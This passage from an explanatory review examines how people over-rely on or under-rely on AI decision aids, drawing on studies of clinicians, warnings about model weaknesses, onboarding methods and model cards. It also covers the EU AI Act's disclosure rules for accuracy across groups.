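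However, wrong advice did almost no harm in their own experiment. They interpret this as resilience, but the doctors would have made few correct diagnoses even without the aid. If 153 doctors each saw an average of 2.5 cases with wrong advice and would have diagnosed 11.5% of them correctly on their own, the aid could have changed only about 44 correct diagnoses to wrong ones in the whole experiment. Resilience also seemed to depend on whether doctors saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Among doctors who received written explanations from a language model, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the advice first.

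A separate experiment varied only the patient, keeping the case and the advice the same. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions, then consulted GPT-4 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 points for each.

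These physicians seem to have relied on the AI about equally for both patients, as uniform trust would predict. But with 25 physicians in each group and only one case, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The physicians also had no reason to rely on the AI more for one patient than the other, because its advice was equally good for both and the symptoms were equally hard to interpret, unlike in skin disease, where the patient's skin changes what the doctor sees.

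Patients can also be grouped by how rare their disease is. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI help reduced the differences in physicians' accuracy between common and rare diseases. Physicians had the most to gain on rare diseases, where they were least accurate alone. The same would happen in the invented example if the AI were about equally accurate across patient groups and physicians accepted its advice equally often for each group.

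### Experienced clinicians and misleading advice

Clinicians who use an aid for years might learn where it fails. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the flagged clots to accepting almost all of them.

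Growing agreement could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the tool was, or that they had become less careful. If the tool is less accurate for some patients and radiologists came to accept its findings equally for everyone, their uniform trust became more harmful as they gained experience. The published results are not divided by patient group, so they cannot show whether this happened.

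*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposed a stress test that compares people's accuracy before and after they receive wrong advice. Liu applied the test to an existing experiment in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology each made 24 judgments. On the five cases with misleading advice, their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, and they kept 85% of their initial judgments that were correct. In a similar experiment on art, participants without professional training kept 67%, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

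The dermatology participants resisted bad advice partly because they resisted advice in general. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. If they were also right about 51% of the time on the 19 cases with good advice, the AI corrected about 0.9 wrong judgments per person and spoiled about 0.4 right ones, so it helped them very little. Liu argues for reporting both effects, since someone who ignores an AI completely would pass a test that used only misleading advice.

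Another of Liu's analyses shows how slowly people adjust when an aid gets worse. In a chess experiment, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 moves. Participants' accuracy fell from 70% to 21% over the next five moves and recovered only to 33% over the following five. They used the weaker AI on every move, whereas a doctor whose aid is less accurate for one group encounters the problem only when seeing a patient from that group.

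Liu's dermatology results are not divided by skin tone either, nor are those in *DermINO* (2025). Clinicians who used the DermINO model tended to repeat its mistakes, but its developers had not yet systematically tested its fairness across skin tones, sexes or ages.

### The missing comparison

We don't know whether clinicians notice ordinary differences in an aid's accuracy between groups of patients. None of these experiments gave clinicians a realistic aid that was less accurate for one group and then compared how often they accepted its right and wrong suggestions for each group. Groh's aid was equally accurate across groups, Jabbour's models had deliberate and extreme biases, and Goh's physicians received equally good advice for both patients.

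Groh and colleagues have made their data available, so other researchers could test part of the argument about weaker checking. Primary-care doctors diagnosed about 800 images of dark skin showing the eight main diseases. Average accuracies suggest that the doctors were wrong and the aid was right on roughly 500 of these, which is enough to check whether doctors rejected correct suggestions more often on dark skin.

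Wrong suggestions are harder to study because the doctors were right and the aid wrong on perhaps 25 of the same images. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 40% in how often doctors accept wrong suggestions, a researcher would need about 80 such cases in each group, and more if several came from the same doctor. Easier cases would help because doctors would make more correct diagnoses that a wrong suggestion could change.

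Even a large experiment of this kind would last minutes or hours, so it could not show whether clinicians adjust over years of practice. Hospital records like those of the radiologists could show this if they included each patient's group and a later test that established whether the clinician or the AI was right.

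## Telling users where a model fails

Users learn slowly where a model fails, so it seems sensible to tell them. Developers can measure accuracy for separate groups and share the figures. But users who learn of any weakness may trust the system less for everything.

Suppose the caseworker handles equal numbers of English and Somali letters and accepts 95% of the assistant's summaries in each language. Her office then tells her that the Somali summaries are much less accurate. If she still accepts 95% of the English summaries but only 45% of the Somali ones, her trust has become more specific. If she accepts 70% of both, she has only become more suspicious. Her overall acceptance rate is 70% either way, so to tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure reliance separately where the model is strong and where it is weak.

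### Errors that people can learn to expect

People can act on a warning only if they recognise the cases it applies to. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes such cases easy to learn. They define a model's error boundary as the division between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. A boundary is parsimonious if a few features describe it, and stochastic if errors depend partly on chance.

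Their participants played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Participants could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

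Participants earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also earned less when the objects had more features. Learning could be slow. Marvin failed on all small circles, but one participant first learned to override it only on small red ones and kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, although she saw the result of every choice.

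Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistent the errors were. In three conditions, Marvin was always right outside the failure region and misclassified 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. Participants' choices improved with experience in all three, though less consistent errors were harder to learn. In a fourth condition, Marvin misclassified 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, and the share of participants who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

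The pay may explain part of this failure. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the region, accepting an answer there earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right. A participant who stopped trusting Marvin altogether therefore lost very little. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 people in each condition, which makes learning look easier than it was.

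Most real models resemble the fourth condition, including the caseworker's assistant, which makes some errors in English too. Telling people about a weakness could therefore help most when they would learn little about it from using the model. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

People who understand a failure can sometimes avoid it without giving up the AI's help. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which the AI stopped attacking under certain conditions, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who knew this rule could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI.

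### Stating the accuracy for one kind of case

The most direct way to tell users where a model fails is to give its accuracy on the kind of case at hand. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults recommendations from real image models on two tasks, telling similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs showed more people. Each task had four subtasks, on which the models' accuracy ranged from 72% to about 90%. For some subtasks, participants could or had to watch four short videos, one of which gave the model's accuracy on that subtask.

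Among people who watched that video, the stated accuracy had no correlation with how often they followed the model. People who watched any of the videos agreed with the model more often, whether its recommendation was right or wrong. When participants had to watch all four videos, they agreed with recommendations about crowds 8 percentage points more often than when they saw only the recommendation. For animals, the increase was 3.7 points and not statistically significant. The information seems to have raised trust everywhere, unlike either outcome in the caseworker example.

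The missing correlation is less serious than it sounds, because anyone who wanted to follow whoever was more accurate had reason to follow the model on nearly every subtask. Without help, participants judged 59% of the animals and 72% of the crowds correctly, and every stated accuracy was at least 72%. A subtask with a stated accuracy of 50% would have been a better test.

Participants did respond to clues in individual cases. Suresh and colleagues separated wrong recommendations that looked normal from those with a warning sign, such as a dark photograph or very low probabilities for both animals. The table shows how often participants followed each kind.

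| Recommendation | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong, looked normal | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| Wrong, with a warning sign | 71.6% | 59.4% |

After watching the video about the model's prediction, people with stronger math skills tended to reject the animal recommendations with warning signs more often, while those with weaker skills tended to accept them more often. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the same figures can make some people's trust more specific and other people's less specific.

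### Warnings about bias and fragility

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, compared showing people a model's biased record with explicitly warning them of the bias. Participants repeatedly chose one of two models to invest imaginary money with. One was fair and the other was biased but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% to both men and women, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. In the main experiment, 1,326 people saw the returns for each gender and made 48 choices.

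Women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%. When participants were investing for themselves, it mattered a great deal whom the other model favoured:

| Participants | Chose the fair model when the biased one favoured their gender | Chose the fair model when the biased one favoured the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.3% | 49.6% |
| Women | 26.1% | 68.5% |

People evidently read and used the figures for their own group. The figures were simple, the participants knew which group they belonged to, and the two models appeared side by side. A doctor deciding whether to accept one diagnosis may know the patient's group but lacks the other two advantages.

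In a later experiment, 209 people saw similar returns as bar charts, sometimes with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models. Without a warning, participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was on the fair one. The charts already showed which model was biased, so the correct warning gave no new information and the false one contradicted the chart.

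The warning also did not name the gender the model was biased against, so although it could make people avoid the model, it could not help them decide whether the model would work well for them. Gaba and colleagues measured choices between two models, so their results cannot show whether people who kept using a biased model would have relied on it less for one group than for the other. A designer can also reduce reliance without disclosing anything, for example by presenting the model plainly, as with the mathematics AI.

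A more detailed warning had much less effect in an experiment by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 adults in the United Kingdom predictions from an AI that assesses skin lesions for melanoma. One group first learned that slight rotation, blurring or a change in brightness could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, both, or none. Everyone then rated 15 predictions without learning which were right.

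Participants who received the warning scored higher on a check of whether they had noticed the AI's limitations. But the warning changed their ratings of individual predictions only slightly and inconsistently, mainly in comparison with people who had seen no examples. It did not reliably affect scores on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants received no feedback.

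Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the introductory information. They suggest that participants noticed differences in prediction quality, but much of the 31% could arise even if nobody did. For example, if everyone rated every prediction 70, participants would be perfectly calibrated on a set with 70% accuracy but off by 20 points on a set with 50% accuracy. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

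The warning was about distorted images, but the published analysis does not compare ratings of images that were more and less likely to cause errors. It therefore cannot show whether trust became more specific. Average ratings stayed at about 70 out of 100, so there is no sign that trust collapsed overall.

### Notes on the cases where the AI is weak

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closest to the test in the caseworker example. They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked without AI, a third with a simulated AI, and a third with the same AI plus notes on its weak points. Both AI groups were told the AI was 90% accurate.

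Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 cases from one weak group and 1 of the 5 from another. For reviews, the weak groups were short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, one weak group was a pair of similar wren species and the other was a pair of similar woodpecker species. When a case belonged to a weak group, a note gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case or how often it confused the two species.

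On the ordinary cases, where relying on the AI was nearly always right, the notes did not reduce accuracy. Judging by the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, people with the notes were 20.5 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people without AI, and people with the AI alone were 13.5 points more accurate than people without it. For satellite images, the gains were 5.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the notes made people rely more on the AI where it was strong. These gains are consistent with that conclusion, but none of the differences between having the notes and having only the AI was statistically significant on these cases.

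There is good reason to expect this effect, because when a note appears only on weak cases, its absence is a sign that the AI can be trusted. A general warning at the start gives no such reassurance.

On the weak cases, the notes clearly helped with only one of the six groups. People could tell the two woodpeckers apart fairly well without AI, did worse when the AI misled them, and recovered when they saw the notes. With satellite images, people were about 90% accurate on their own and corrected the AI's errors without being told about them.

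For the fake reviews, the notes made no significant difference on either weak group, although they contained nearly everything a participant needed. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on every weak case and accepted the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, compared with 22 for accepting every answer. Participants who saw the notes averaged fewer than 22. They may have understood that the AI was unreliable without realising that reversing its answers would help, or they may have felt uneasy about choosing an answer only because the AI had rejected it.

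The notes made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have missed the change in the woodpecker results.

### Training people before they use the AI

A developer can also teach users about a model's weak areas in advance. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), the task was to answer questions about short passages of text. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples chosen to represent different topics. After each example, they saw whether the AI had been right, looked at related examples and wrote down a lesson.

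They then got 15 new questions, seven of which the AI answered correctly. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI without first seeing its answer. Another 50 people had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding, which gave them an advantage.

Only 25 of the 50 trained people drew the right lessons, such as that the AI was bad at a particular topic. Others wrote lessons that were too broad or irrelevant. The published scores allow a rough calculation of how often each group used the AI on its strong and weak topics, treating the score for delegated questions as the share answered correctly:

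| Group | Used the AI where it was right | Used the AI where it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, accurate lessons | 61% | 47% | 14 points |
| Trained, inaccurate lessons | 63% | 55% | 8 points |
| Untrained, could see the AI's answers | 61% | 39% | 22 points |

People with accurate lessons were somewhat more selective, and they scored 9 points higher overall than people with inaccurate ones. But they still used the AI on nearly half of the questions it got wrong, often ignoring lessons they had written themselves and could reread on the screen. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have helped more than knowing its weak topics. The experiment had no group without both the training and the answers, so it cannot show how much the training helped compared with guessing.

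### Finding the regions automatically

The trained participants had to describe the AI's weak areas for themselves, and half of them did it badly. In Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, a computer wrote the descriptions instead. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers collect cases with the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without help, and a record of whether people relied on the AI.
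2. A model converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar images or texts have similar lists.
3. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habits, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it. The groups must be neither too small nor too large, and most cases in each should call for the same action.
4. A language model describes each group. The program then looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that do not, and asks for a better description.

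The first description of one group of road images was highways at night in various weather. The program found an image of a busy city street at night that resembled this description but was outside the group. The final description specified a clear and uncongested highway at night.

The researchers tested the method on people who had to say whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each main condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 images.

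| Condition | Accuracy | Share of images on which people pressed "Use AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Training with described regions | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Training with examples but no descriptions | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| No training, advice on each image | 81.4% | 21.4% |

Training with the described regions raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over no training, while training without descriptions produced no significant gain. Mozannar and colleagues therefore suggest that the described regions caused the gain. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added nothing.

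The results give reliance only as an average, so they do not show whether people used the AI more where it was strong than where it was weak. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so using the AI on 9% more images chosen at random would have left accuracy almost unchanged. The improvement therefore suggests that people either chose those images very well or also improved in ways that the button did not record, such as copying the AI's answer by hand or looking more carefully.

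Training made no difference when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 75.0% without training and 74.4% with it, and people used the AI's answer on about 40% of questions either way. The model was much more accurate than the participants and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which may have left little for the training to add. People who received only advice on each question were less accurate, at 69.8%, though this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also took 6 seconds longer per question.

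### What happens when the region is wrong

The researchers tested whether their algorithm finds real weaknesses by planting regions in which a simulated AI or person was unreliable. They compared the regions it found with the planted ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The algorithm scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images. Competing methods scored about the same.

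The regions could still be useful, since advice based on them reduced errors on new cases. But people remember the description, not the numbers behind it. If the AI's true weakness is glare and the description mentions highways at night, they will distrust the AI on highways without glare and trust it on city streets with glare.

A simple calculation shows how accurate a warning must be. Suppose that a user ignores the AI on every case the warning covers. Let q be the share of those cases in which the AI really is weak, h the user's own accuracy, and w and s the AI's accuracy where it is weak and where it is strong. The warning changes her accuracy on these cases by

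q(h − w) − (1 − q)(s − h)

If the AI is right on 50% of weak cases and 90% of strong ones, a user who is right 70% of the time benefits from ignoring it when warned only if more than half of the cases the warning covers are truly weak. If she is right only 60% of the time, more than three quarters must be weak. A less skilled user therefore needs a more precise warning, and a user who is less accurate than the AI even on its weak cases should not ignore the AI.

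People may not notice that a warning is false, as the label on the fair investment model shows. A correct description can also go out of date. Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing one failure may cause others, so each new version of a model needs new descriptions.

### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

A developer can explain each output and leave users to spot bad reasoning, instead of stating where the model fails. The heatmaps shown to hospital clinicians did not help them spot bad reasoning. Explanations can also be less accurate for the groups that users need to check.

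In *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues studied explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simple one that people can read. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. Using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, they found that fidelity differed significantly between groups of people. Training methods that protect the worst-served group reduced the gaps in some settings but not in all, so the researchers recommend telling users about any remaining gaps.

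Overall fidelity hides gaps between subgroups, just as overall accuracy does. If an explanation matches the model on only 76% of a small group's cases, a user checking it for bias against that group would see the wrong reasoning in about a quarter of them.

### Model cards and the law

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, training data and limits, and report its accuracy for different groups. The traffic-light experiment used a similar card, which gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for images with one to four, and 86% for images with none.

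These figures are awkward to use, because a participant who knew how many traffic lights an image contained would not need the AI. She always knows the AI's answer, though, and can use it to judge how likely the AI is to be right. If half of the images have one to four lights and the rest have none, the AI is right 82% of the time when it reports a light and 69% of the time when it reports none. Few people would work this out from the card, so a developer could give those two figures directly.

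All participants in that experiment saw the card, so the results cannot show whether it helped. Participants who had the card and the AI but no training were no more accurate than people working alone.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires a similar disclosure for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must supply instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this duty to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

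The experiments offer little evidence that users would act on such figures. The investors used returns for their own gender, but people who watched a video about accuracy on their subtask did not follow the model more when the figure was higher. In both experiments, the researchers showed participants the figures. None of the studies tested whether people look them up in a separate document. The duty in Article 13 is owed to the organisation that deploys the system, so a hospital could receive accuracy figures for every group of patients without its doctors seeing them.
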